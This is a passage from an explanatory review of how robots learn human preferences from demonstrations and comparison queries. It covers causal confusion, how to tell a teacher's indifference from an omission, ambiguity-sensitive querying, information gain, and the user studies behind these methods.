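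Spurious correlations cause trouble even with feature traces, which isolate a single feature. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train networks on positions and orientations together because of such correlations in the raw state, and they reported results only for networks that received one or the other.

### When the robot mistakes an effect for a cause

Some accidental patterns come from the teacher's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that learns from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the policy drives, it brakes only if the light is already on. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the road, and it drives well.

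de Haan and colleagues reproduced this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the policy could see. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. With the same demonstrations, policies that had this extra information either needed many more examples to do as well as the others or never managed it. They also cite earlier driving results, in which a policy that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but had about twice as many collisions. Testing a policy on more recordings of the teacher won't reveal the error, because in those recordings the light still comes on whenever the driver brakes.

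Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find out which subset to hide. The robot either tries the resulting policies and measures their performance, or asks the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most. Both options need more than recorded demonstrations. The first needs a score for the robot's performance, which may not exist if the task is to learn what someone wants.

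Rewards learned from comparisons have the same weakness. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) found that irrelevant features, errors in people's answers and missing information about the state can all make a learned reward worse. A robot that optimises such a reward tends to move into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, notes that this confusion occurred in three robot tasks even with many comparisons.

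Researchers have since proposed many remedies, such as *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where the teacher was looking to guide training. But according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of them works on another form. The general alternative is to keep asking the expert what to do as the robot runs, which is expensive. The 2026 paper studies a system in which part of the correct output is already in the input. Copying it solves the training problem exactly, and no amount of data removes the shortcut.

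### Asking people what is irrelevant

The person teaching the robot often knows at once that a detail doesn't matter, but has no reason to mention it. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, draw out this knowledge with counterfactual demonstrations, which show how the robot would have behaved if something in the scene had been different. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a red mug and fails when the mug is blue. The demonstration shows the user that the robot would have succeeded with a red one, which suggests that colour caused the failure. The user can then say whether colour matters. If it doesn't, the engineers can recolour the mug in the training data, so that colour no longer predicts what the robot should do.

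This takes much less effort than demonstrating the task with mugs of every colour, and different users can give different answers. But the robot can only ask about details that its software can identify and change. Merker and colleagues point out that the method looks for situations missing from the training data, rather than for features the teacher neglected. Even when the robot knows that colour is irrelevant, it still has to learn how far to keep the mug from the laptop.

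### How long should the list be?

A short list of features works well if it is complete. In Mehta and Losey's comparison, the list-based method, DemPref, beat the networks when it had all three features, but when one was missing, further answers made it worse. A robot that learns from raw states avoids this failure but usually needs more data. For their tests on a real arm, Hwang and colleagues collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, 24 for each of 50 preferences. Few people would give a household robot 24 demonstrations for every preference.

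Giving the robot a long list of named features only partly solves the problem. The robot could ask the person which ones matter, but Merker and colleagues warn that presenting many candidates when only a few matter tires people and makes their answers worse. A language model can shorten the list by removing features that seem irrelevant, but it may remove one that this particular person cares about.

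For a robot arm with a few objects on a desk, it is probably most practical to start with a short list of features, watch for low confidence and ask the person to teach what is missing. This works for features that people can name and trace, but less reliably as the list grows. Bobu and colleagues note that the more wishes a robot can represent, the more easily it can explain any single demonstration, even one that depends on a feature it lacks. Each added feature therefore makes the next missing one harder to detect, and the robot needs many varied demonstrations before it can tell that no set of weights explains them all.

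## How can a robot tell indifference from an omission?

Even with a complete list of features, a robot can't tell why the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care about it but have been watching the cup. Economists face the same difficulty when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay) describes someone who reads only the first page of search results and picks the best item there. They may have liked an item on the second page more, so their choice doesn't show that they prefer the chosen item to the ones they didn't see.

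### A separate coefficient for each feature

Since a single β can't describe someone who is careful with the cup but careless about the laptop, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

Here βᵢ measures how reliably the demonstrations follow the person's wishes about feature i. A teacher who concentrates on the cup has a high β for uprightness and a β near zero for distance from the laptop.

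The formula contains βᵢ and wᵢ only as a product, so setting either to zero removes the feature. An indifferent person (wᵢ = 0) and an inattentive one (βᵢ = 0) therefore produce the same demonstrations on average. If the person wasn't attending to the laptop, the data would look the same whether their weight on it was 2, −2 or 200.

In the two-path example, where the robot considered only an indifferent person and an attentive one who cared, one far and one near demonstration lowered the probability of caring to 0.30. Now add a third hypothesis, that the person cares (weight 2) but wasn't attending (β = 0). Such a person takes the far path half the time, just as an indifferent person does. If each hypothesis starts at one third, the probabilities are:

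| Demonstrations | Indifferent | Cares and attended | Cares but did not attend at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 far, 1 near | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 5 far, 5 near | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 far, 1 near, then 1 far while attending to the laptop | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1 far, 1 near, then 3 far while attending to the laptop | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

After the mixed pair, the robot assigns a total probability of 0.59 to the person caring about the laptop. This depends heavily on the prior. Two of the three hypotheses involve caring, so the robot started at 0.67 and the demonstrations lowered that probability. If the robot had instead given indifference a prior of one half and each of the other hypotheses one quarter, it would have ended at 0.42.

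More demonstrations of the same kind can rule out an attentive person who cares, but they leave the ratio between indifference and inattention at its prior value. The robot can change that ratio only with demonstrations in which it has reason to believe the person was attending. Three such demonstrations, all far from the laptop, raise the probability that the person cares to 0.89.

That figure assumes that an indifferent person would still take the far path only half the time after the robot mentioned the laptop. But they might take the question as a hint that they should keep away from it. If they then took the far path 88% of the time, as someone who cares would, the new demonstrations would give the robot no evidence about whether they care.

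### When behaviour shows what a person overlooked

Inattention sometimes affects behaviour in ways that indifference doesn't. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe someone who wants coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. The only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows all the routes will conclude that she prefers fast food.

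Rane and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who moved through three mazes without knowing about the shortcuts. The demonstrator reached their preferred goal only in the maze where the way to it was open. Standard inverse reinforcement learning confidently inferred that they preferred the other goal. A model that inferred both what the person wanted and what they had noticed identified the preferred goal correctly, and 100 people who watched the same routes reasoned in much the same way. The crucial evidence came from the open maze, which showed where the person went when they didn't need a shortcut.

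*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who tends to overlook ice. Driving on ice carries no penalty in itself, but the car may slide into something. The paper then fits standard inverse reinforcement learning to the driving, allowing for a hidden reward for crossing ice. The best-fitting model is much noisier than the original driver and largely avoids one of two ice patches that the driver crossed about equally often. A driver who likes ice but knows it is slippery plans for the slide, unlike one who overlooks the ice.

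They then inferred what each simulated driver tended to overlook, assuming that the driver's rewards were known. This worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, where the penalty for a crash is so large that drivers pay attention whatever their bias. They left inferring rewards and attention together, and testing the method on real people, to future work.

The robot has fewer clues about the laptop than about the ice or the courtyard, because the laptop doesn't change how the arm moves or which routes are open. Someone who overlooks the laptop therefore moves the arm the same way as someone who doesn't care about it. Changing how much else the person has to watch might help the robot tell the two apart. Someone who keeps well away from the laptop when the mug is empty, but not when it is full, probably cares about the laptop. Without such a comparison, the robot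 has to ask the person whether the laptop matters.

### From a wide spread to a question

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, treats high variation in a feature as a reason to ask about it. Someone who is keeping a cup level holds it at nearly the same angle every time, while a feature that nobody is controlling tends to vary. According to *Shades of Success* (2026), methods that learn a task's constraints commonly treat consistency across demonstrations as a sign of relevance, and some use the variation to decide how closely the robot must follow the demonstrated path.

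The robot first computes the variance of each feature across the n demonstrations:

σᵢ² = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ (φᵢ(ξⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ)²

where φ̄ᵢ is the feature's average. A raw variance means little, because tilt and distance have different scales and some features vary more than others whatever the teacher does. The researchers therefore simulate teachers for comparison. With four features there are 16 possible subsets, and for each subset a simulated teacher gives 20 demonstrations that optimise those features and ignore the rest. The researchers repeatedly draw ten of the 20 and record the variances. This gives each feature two reference distributions, one for teachers who optimise it and one for teachers who ignore it.

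The robot then compares every possible set U of underspecified features:

P(U | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(U) × Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | teacher ignores i if i is in U, optimises i otherwise)

Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is four times as likely from a teacher who ignores that feature as from one who optimises it, while the variance in tilt is ten times as likely from a teacher who optimises tilt as from one who ignores it. If these are the only two features and every possible set of underspecified features starts out equally likely, the probability that only laptop distance is underspecified is 4/5 × 10/11 = 0.73. The robot picks the most probable set. Before this calculation, a language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

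A high variance only shows that the teacher wasn't controlling the feature. The simulated teachers who "ignore" the laptop have a β of zero, which gives the same variances as a weight of zero. The method therefore relies on the language model to guess what people generally care about, and on the person's new demonstrations to resolve the remaining uncertainty. The robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind.

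### Fitting the two batches differently

The final step fits one set of reward weights to both batches of demonstrations but assumes that the teacher attended to different features in each. The features the robot flagged get a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the targeted ones, and the other features get the reverse. The researchers choose both values by testing on simulated teachers.

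This can make a large difference. Suppose five of ten original demonstrations pass far from the laptop and five pass near it, and the person then gives four targeted demonstrations, three far from it and one near it. Pooling all 14 gives a best-fitting weight of 0.29 on the laptop. If β for the laptop is zero in the original batch, those ten demonstrations don't affect the estimate, and the weight is 1.1.

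If the person really is indifferent, however, the robot has discarded ten demonstrations that were good evidence of it. An indifferent person would take the far path at least three times out of four in 31% of cases, so the robot would quite often learn a preference that doesn't exist. Wrongly flagging a feature that the person taught well also discards good evidence. Merker and colleagues' follow-up work uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons instead of asking for more demonstrations. They found that wrong flags made the robot's choices worse until new answers replaced the lost information.

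### What the simulation tested

In simulation, Merker and colleagues gave the robot ten initial demonstrations from a teacher who ignored one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. They scored the learned reward by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. They compared this robot with robots that asked about randomly chosen features and with an "oracle" robot that was told which features the teacher had ignored.

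With one underspecified feature, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying beat random questions in all four cases and came close to the oracle. When the teacher had ignored the cup, the person or the laptop, the robot learned faster and reached a higher score. But when the teacher had ignored height above the table, the robot's score was already high before it asked anything, because trajectories that did well on the other three features often did well on height too. A gap in the teaching therefore doesn't always harm the robot's behaviour.

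The method kept an advantage when two features were underspecified, but the size of the advantage depended on which two. With four added distractors (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), it did at least as well as random questions in every case. It also matched the oracle in a simpler task, where a robot crossed a five-by-five grid while avoiding an obstacle.

The simulated teachers fitted the method's assumptions exactly. They either optimised a feature or ignored it, and when the robot asked about one, they controlled only that feature. They also cared about all four relevant features. The simulation therefore shows that the robot can find features that an idealised teacher left out, but it hardly tests whether the robot would recognise indifference to a feature that most people care about.

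### What changed when people heard an explanation

In the twelve-person study on a real arm, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every round. The underspecified feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. The score rose (by 0.021) only when the robot named the underspecified feature, and fell slightly after a plain request or after people watched the robot. These explanations did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001).

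Most of this advantage seems to come from how the researchers fitted the reward. They used the special weighting for the round that gained 0.021 and the ordinary fit for the other two. With the ordinary fit, the score after explanations fell by 0.017, about the same as in the other rounds. When they applied the special weighting to all three rounds, explanations were still ahead, but the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183).

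So the new demonstrations themselves may not have been much better. An explanation may help mainly by justifying the robot's assumptions about what the person was paying attention to. But a study of twelve people could easily miss a modest improvement in the demonstrations.

The explanations did change how people moved. Their average distances from the laptop and the person were about the same as in the other rounds, but participants differed more from each other on the features the robot hadn't named, as though they had stopped worrying about them. They also differed more on the feature it had named. In the task about distance from a person, the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 after a plain request to 0.099 after an explanation.

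Merker and colleagues think this happened because people understood the explanation in two ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance, which brought the mug closer than before. Others kept the mug as far away as they could. A robot that says "I don't know how far to stay from the laptop when I pass it" might get more consistent answers, but the researchers didn't test other wordings.

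Merker and colleagues also expected explanations to reduce workload and to be the most popular method, but neither happened. Workload scores didn't differ significantly between explanations (25.6), plain requests (28.1) and watching the robot (28.3). With all three methods, people still pushed the same arm through the same motion. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred the plain request. Some of those who preferred watching said it gave them a specific path to correct.

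The study doesn't show how well the robot can diagnose real teachers, because the researchers made sure it always named the right feature. The study also couldn't show whether the robot can recognise indifference, because everyone was told to care about all four goals.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all. If people in the two-path example answer correctly 90% of the time, a single "yes" after the mixed pair would raise the probability that the person cares from 0.59 to 0.93, a larger increase than three targeted demonstrations would produce. The person would still have to show or tell the robot how much the laptop matters, but an indifferent person could skip the extra demonstrations.

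### When consistency is only habit

The diagnosis depends on low variance being a sign of care. Research on human movement offers some support in the minimal intervention principle, which says that people correct errors that affect the task and leave other variation uncorrected. But Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015), in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, found that this pattern fades with practice. Participants moved a hand through a series of targets until they had succeeded 50 times. At first, the hand's path varied less at the targets than between them. With practice, the paths between targets became more alike too, although the task didn't require it. In five of six tasks, the difference in variance between targets and midpoints shrank significantly.

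A practised teacher might therefore carry the cup past the laptop at the same distance in every demonstration out of habit. The robot would find little variation in the distance, assume that the teacher had chosen it deliberately, and never ask about it.

A scene can also keep the variance low. If the laptop is at the far end of a long desk, every sensible path may pass it at about the same distance. Teachers who care about the laptop and teachers who ignore it then have nearly identical reference distributions, so the observed variance barely helps the robot tell them apart. Merker and colleagues list poor coverage of situations as one cause of underspecification, but their test can't detect it when the feature barely changes.

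High variance is also ambiguous. In the user study, demonstrations varied more among people who deliberately paid attention to the named feature than among people who had heard only a plain request. A robot that pooled the first group's demonstrations might infer that they had neglected the feature it had asked them to show.

### Partial attention and linked features

The method treats each feature as either optimised or ignored throughout a set of demonstrations. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that attention may change even within a single trajectory. Attention can also be partial. If someone's weight on the laptop is 2 but their β for it is only 0.5, they take the far path 73% of the time, as often as a fully attentive person with a weight of 1. A robot that classes the laptop as optimised will learn half the true weight. If it classes the laptop as ignored, it will discount demonstrations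 that contain some information.

da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that attention also spreads between neighbouring objects. People planned routes through mazes on a screen and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to be more aware of an obstacle if they had noticed the ones closest to it, and less aware of it if they had noticed the ones furthest away. They were also more likely to miss an obstacle that mattered when obstacles that didn't matter surrounded it. The size of these effects varied considerably from person to person.

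These are self-reports about a screen task, but a similar effect could occur at a desk. A teacher watching a cup as it passes the laptop may notice the laptop, then forget it when the cup is elsewhere. On a cluttered desk, they may overlook the laptop among the papers. Neither case can be described by a single β for the laptop that is the same in every scene and independent of the β for the cup.

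The method also assumes that the variances are independent once we know which features the teacher optimised. *Physical Interaction as Communication* gives a counterexample, in which someone pushes a robot's arm to bring the coffee closer to the table and accidentally tilts the cup. If the push differs each time, both height and tilt will vary, and the robot will count one awkward movement as two separate pieces of evidence. Conversely, if the laptop stands against a wall, a teacher who carefully controls the distance to the laptop also keeps the distance to the wall steady. The robot will treat both features as well taught, although the teacher never thought about the wall.

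The three-hypothesis calculation also assumes that people are as likely to overlook something they care about as to attend to it. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) suggests otherwise. Across nine measures and 825 participants, people attended more to the obstacles in a maze that mattered more to a good plan. If teaching a robot works the same way, people will rarely overlook what matters most to them, and omission is more plausible for mild preferences than for strong ones. But pushing a heavy robot arm while keeping a mug level takes more effort than planning a route on a screen, and that extra effort could make people neglect even things they care about a lot.

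## Which questions should the robot ask?

When a robot infers that its teacher may have overlooked the laptop, asking for another demonstration makes the person repeat a task they have already struggled with. A preference query is easier because the robot shows the person two trajectories and they say which is better, without having to control the arm. They also judge what the robot does for them, which the driving studies suggest is a better guide to their wishes than how they would do the task themselves.

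The standard model of the answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisily rational model with only two options, A and B:

P(A | w) = exp(β w·φ(A)) / (exp(β w·φ(A)) + exp(β w·φ(B)))

The probability of a demonstration has a denominator that covers every trajectory the person could have produced. When the robot asks the person to choose between two options it picked itself, the denominator covers only those two, so the robot can compute the probability exactly.

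### What an answer is worth

A robot could show people thousands of different pairs, and most would teach it little. It can rank them by information gain, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. An answer that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer the robot can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a query Q is

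gain(Q) = H(answer | Q) − average over w of H(answer | Q, w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's weights, because people don't always answer consistently. The robot estimates both terms using weights sampled from its current beliefs.

In the laptop example, after one far and one near demonstration, the robot put the probability that the person cares about the laptop at 0.59. Suppose it now asks the person to choose between a far path and a near path that are otherwise identical. Someone who cares (weight 2, β = 1) picks the far path 88% of the time, and someone indifferent picks it half the time. The robot therefore expects "far" with probability 0.72, so its uncertainty about the answer is 0.85 bits. If it knew the person's weight, its uncertainty would be 0.53 bits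 for a caring person and 1 bit for an indifferent one, or 0.72 on average. The difference, 0.13 bits, is how much the robot can expect to learn about the weight from the answer. If both paths passed the laptop at the same distance, the weight would not affect the answer, so the query would reveal nothing about it.

An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if the robot considers both answers equally likely and the person would answer the same way every time. Telling 1,000 candidate sets of weights apart therefore takes at least ten such answers. A demonstration can carry much more, since someone who picks one path out of 1,000 could in principle convey about ten bits at once. Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration shows what the person does at every step, while a comparison shows only which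 option they prefer. Much of a demonstration's potential information is lost to clumsiness and inattention, but it is still a quick way to find roughly the right region of weights, which queries can then narrow down.

The robot can also ask about scenes other than the one in front of it. When the laptop stands against the wall, no pair of paths across that desk can show whether the person wants to avoid the laptop or the wall. In a simulator, however, the robot can move the laptop to the right edge and ask again. Suppose the robot considers a weight of 2 on the laptop and a weight of 2 on the wall equally likely. On the new desk, the two routes differ by 0.6 metres in their distance from the laptop and by the same amount in their distance from the wall, so their scores differ by 1.2 in either case. The person would therefore prefer the left route 77% of the time if they care about the laptop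 and 23% of the time if they care about the wall. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, of which 0.78 would remain if it knew the weights, so the answer should provide an average of 0.22 bits of information about the weights. *CRED* (2026) automates this by choosing the environment together with the trajectories to show.

### Starting from demonstrations

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, the list-based method that Mehta and Losey later compared with neural networks. DemPref applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to the person's demonstrations, then uses the resulting beliefs as the prior for a series of preference queries.

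The first tests used simulated people in three settings: a driving simulator, the Lunar Lander game, and a robot arm reaching for a goal past a block. After one demonstration and ten queries, the robot's weights were as accurate as after 30 queries alone in the driving simulator, 35 in Lunar Lander, and 20 with the arm. Giving three demonstrations instead of one helped in Lunar Lander and, early on, in driving. It slowed learning with the arm, because good demonstrations were harder to produce and the poorer ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights.

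Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a goal while keeping its hand low and away from a block. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 queries, and standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. The researchers chose these amounts to make the two methods work about equally well with a simulated teacher. When participants watched the results in a rearranged scene, they judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future training (p = 0.02 for both). Several robots that had learned only from demonstrations put so much weight on avoiding the block that they didn't reach for the goal when the block was closer.

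This comparison probably overstates the advantage of queries. Participants gave demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard, which many found hard, and the advantage might have been smaller if they had guided the arm by hand. They also didn't rate DemPref as easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each query, and one found the queries hard to understand.

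### Questions people can answer

That last complaint arose from how the first version of DemPref chose its queries. It used volume removal, a rule that favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. But an answer is also unpredictable when the person can't tell the options apart. In the laptop example, volume removal gives the choice between the far and the near path a score of 0.40. Showing the same path twice scores 0.50, the highest possible.

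In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues proved that identical options always get the top score under this rule, and replaced the rule with information gain. The formula's second term subtracts the person's own uncertainty, so the robot avoids questions that are hard to answer. For example, a self-driving car learning how fast someone likes to merge shouldn't ask them to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour.

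Groups of 12 to 15 people tested both rules on three tasks, answering 15 queries from each rule without knowing which rule had produced them. They found the information-gain queries easier on every task (p < 0.005). On the two tasks where they also compared the robot's final behaviour, they preferred the behaviour learned from those queries. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) extends the idea by modelling how reliably a person can answer each question.

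The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, and prove that the robot should stop when the penalty exceeds the expected information gain for even the best remaining question. Suppose the penalty for a question about the laptop is 0.1 bits. The first question is expected to yield 0.13 bits, so the robot asks it. If the person picks the far path, the probability that they care about the laptop rises to 0.72, and the next question is expected to yield 0.11 bits, so the robot asks again. If they pick the far path a second time, the probability rises to 0.82 and another question is expected to yield only 0.09 bits, so the robot stops. A designer who thinks protecting the laptop matters more than saving a few seconds of the person's time might set a lower penalty.

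Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before queries. A demonstration gives the robot the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose more informative queries if it already has some idea of the weights. In simulation, this order was consistently better, though only slightly. The argument depends on the noisily rational model describing the demonstrations correctly, which it doesn't if the teacher has overlooked something.

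### Correcting the starting point

Suppose that after ten demonstrations, half of them far from the laptop and half near it, the robot puts the probability that the person cares about the laptop at 0.01. Each time the person chooses the far path in a query, the odds that they care go up by a factor of 1.76. They would have to choose it eight times in a row before the robot thought they were more likely to care than not. If the robot had ignored the demonstrations and started at 0.5, the same eight answers would have raised the probability to 0.99.

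In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct the prior before the first query. They start with the diagnosis from their earlier method, which uses variation between demonstrations to find underspecified features and a language model to find irrelevant ones. They then summarise the robot's beliefs about the weights as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread for each weight, and edit it according to the diagnosis:

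| Diagnosis | Example | Mean of the weight | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| well shown | cup kept upright | as learned from the demonstrations | as learned |
| underspecified | distance from the laptop | 0 | unlimited |
| irrelevant | distance from an apple | 0 | narrow |

The more often the language model labels a feature irrelevant across repeated prompts, the narrower the spread for that feature. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so a robot that chooses queries by ordinary information gain now asks about them.

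The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask them to focus on that feature when comparing the trajectories. It then interprets the answer as if the person had ignored everything else, by setting β to zero for the other features.

Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes. In one, an arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person, and in the other it carried a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that left out one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 cases. After five queries, the trajectories chosen by a robot with the informed prior scored on average 13.0% higher than those chosen by standard active learning. After ten queries, they scored 11.3% higher. The largest gain was 30.8%, after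 four queries in the stove scene, when the teacher had left out both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Most of the improvement seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. A robot that corrected only its beliefs about irrelevant features beat the standard method but not the full method. A second robot, which aimed its queries at the underspecified features but kept the original prior, learned more slowly than the robot with the informed prior.

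In another test, the robot learned from ten queries in a simulated kitchen, and a real arm then carried a knife along the best-scoring paths. When the demonstrations neglected the cat on the counter, the standard method took the knife much closer to the cat than the informed prior did. But when they neglected whether the blade pointed at the cat, all the methods, including random queries, did about equally well. The available trajectories varied so much in blade direction that almost any comparison was informative about it.

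### Twelve people and four kinds of query

Twelve people then answered queries about the coffee task under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten queries about a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten about one that had learned too little about the person. Both the prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Alone, they helped about equally, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002).

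Explanations also made the queries easier to answer, clarified their purpose, and lowered the workload score from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But participants didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. Some liked being told what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

In this study, as in the group's earlier one on demonstrations, the researchers told the robot what the demonstrations left out. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated teacher who ignored exactly one feature, so the results show what a robot can do once it knows what is missing. In simulation, where the robot had to work this out itself, its mistakes reduced the benefit. The researchers also measured success against their own reward weights, although participants may have balanced the four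 goals differently.

It is also unclear how much the explanations improved people's answers. In the explanation conditions, the robot treated each answer as being about only the named feature. A similar adjustment to the fitting accounted for most of the apparent benefit in the earlier study, and this one may also have contributed.

### When one feature has to be weighed against another

In the simulations with one underspecified feature, explanations helped at first, but the robot's score peaked after a few queries and then fell. A small example shows what the robot was missing. Suppose it knows that the weight on keeping the cup upright is 1, and has to determine whether the weight on distance from the laptop is 0.5 or 2. The two values are equally likely, and the person answers quite reliably (β = 5).

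If two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, the person will nearly always choose the farther one, whichever weight is right, so the query yields only 0.04 bits of information. A better query offers one path that is far from the laptop but tilts the cup, and another that is near the laptop but keeps the cup level. The answer then depends on which feature matters more, so the query yields 0.77 bits. But if the robot asks the person to consider only the laptop, they will ignore the tilt, and the query will again yield only 0.04 bits.

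The method makes this worse by limiting the sum of the squared weights to 1. As answers about the laptop accumulate, its estimated weight grows and the others have to shrink. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the cup's can be at most 0.44, even if the person cares about both equally. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot becomes surer about the first one. They haven't tested when to do this, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

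The participants who wanted to balance the features themselves therefore had a good reason. An explanation that names one feature helps the robot find out whether that feature matters, but to learn how much it matters, the robot has to let people weigh it against the others.

### Is answering easier than demonstrating?

Merker and colleagues compared workload between people who answered queries with explanations and the twelve people in their earlier study who guided the arm after a similar explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for guiding the arm (p = 0.002). Overall workload was about 7 points lower for queries, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.205). Excluding physical demand from the score reduced the difference to less than 3 points.

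Queries clearly save physical effort, but there is no good evidence that they save mental effort. With only twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The explanations may matter more than the choice between queries and demonstrations, since queries without explanations had a workload score of about 25, roughly the same as guiding the arm with an explanation.

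Participants watched the queries in a simulator because a real arm can't safely perform every trajectory the robot might ask about. A safety filter would help, but it would also remove the bad options, and Merker and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour overrates the behaviour people reject. To learn how close is too close, the robot therefore has to show the person an animation of coffee passing over a keyboard. This assumes that people react to the animation as they would to the real thing.

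### When there are many features

Ten queries help a lot when only one or two of four relevant features are in doubt. Choosing queries purely for information gain works less well when there are more features. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026), simulated people ranked four trajectories at a time, 30 times over. Each method's score measures how closely the estimated weights matched the direction of the true ones, averaged over the session, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Information gain scored 0.93 with four features but 0.37 with 32. The paper's own method, which keeps the options distinct but moves them towards trajectories the person has ranked highly, scored 0.88 with four and 0.52 with 32. With 32 features, it also generated each query in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for information gain.

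Dennler and colleagues point out that choosing questions by information gain can also make people think the robot has learned nothing. Information gain favours options that score equally under the robot's current estimate, because the robot can't predict which of them the person would prefer. As the estimate improves, these options tend to be mediocre by the person's standards, so the robot keeps showing them behaviour they don't want even as it understands them better.

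Larger models of the person need far more answers. In a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) needed 958 random queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Choosing queries by information gain cut this to 563, and focusing on comparisons near the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes cut it to 413, though few people would answer even that many. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes information gain practical for neural-network rewards, whose many weights are otherwise hard to sample.

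### Asking about the features themselves

People can convey more per question if they also say why they prefer one option. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this with mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. After choosing the better mushroom, people said which one was better on each feature and described which features mattered to their choice.

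The algorithm treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant. In the coffee task, for example, someone might prefer path A, which is 40 centimetres from the laptop and 10 above the table, to path B, which is 20 from the laptop and 15 above the table, and say the laptop was the reason. The robot would then swap the heights and add a second comparison to its data, in which a path 40 centimetres from the laptop and 15 above the table beats one 20 from the laptop and 10 above. With six features and only one mentioned, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

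In simulation, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, gave similar results. People who judged every feature found the task harder and more frustrating than those who only chose between mushrooms, and took longer. Those who judged every feature and also described what mattered showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. This may be chance, since the groups were small and these people had strictly more to do. Participants also had a formula for how tasty each feature made a mushroom. Someone with a robot in their kitchen has no such formula and might find it much harder to say which features influenced a choice.

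In the two-path example, asking directly whether the laptop matters gives 0.52 bits of information if people answer correctly 90% of the time. That is four times as much as asking them to compare the far path with the near one.

What people leave unsaid is much weaker evidence. A teacher who forgot about the laptop while guiding the arm may forget it again when explaining a choice, and Peng and colleagues' method would then treat the omission as indifference and carry that mistake into many new comparisons. The method limits the damage by swapping only the values that appear in the two options, so it doesn't assume that an unmentioned feature never matters. A robot could be even more careful by asking about the laptop by name and treating it as irrelevant only if the person says it is.

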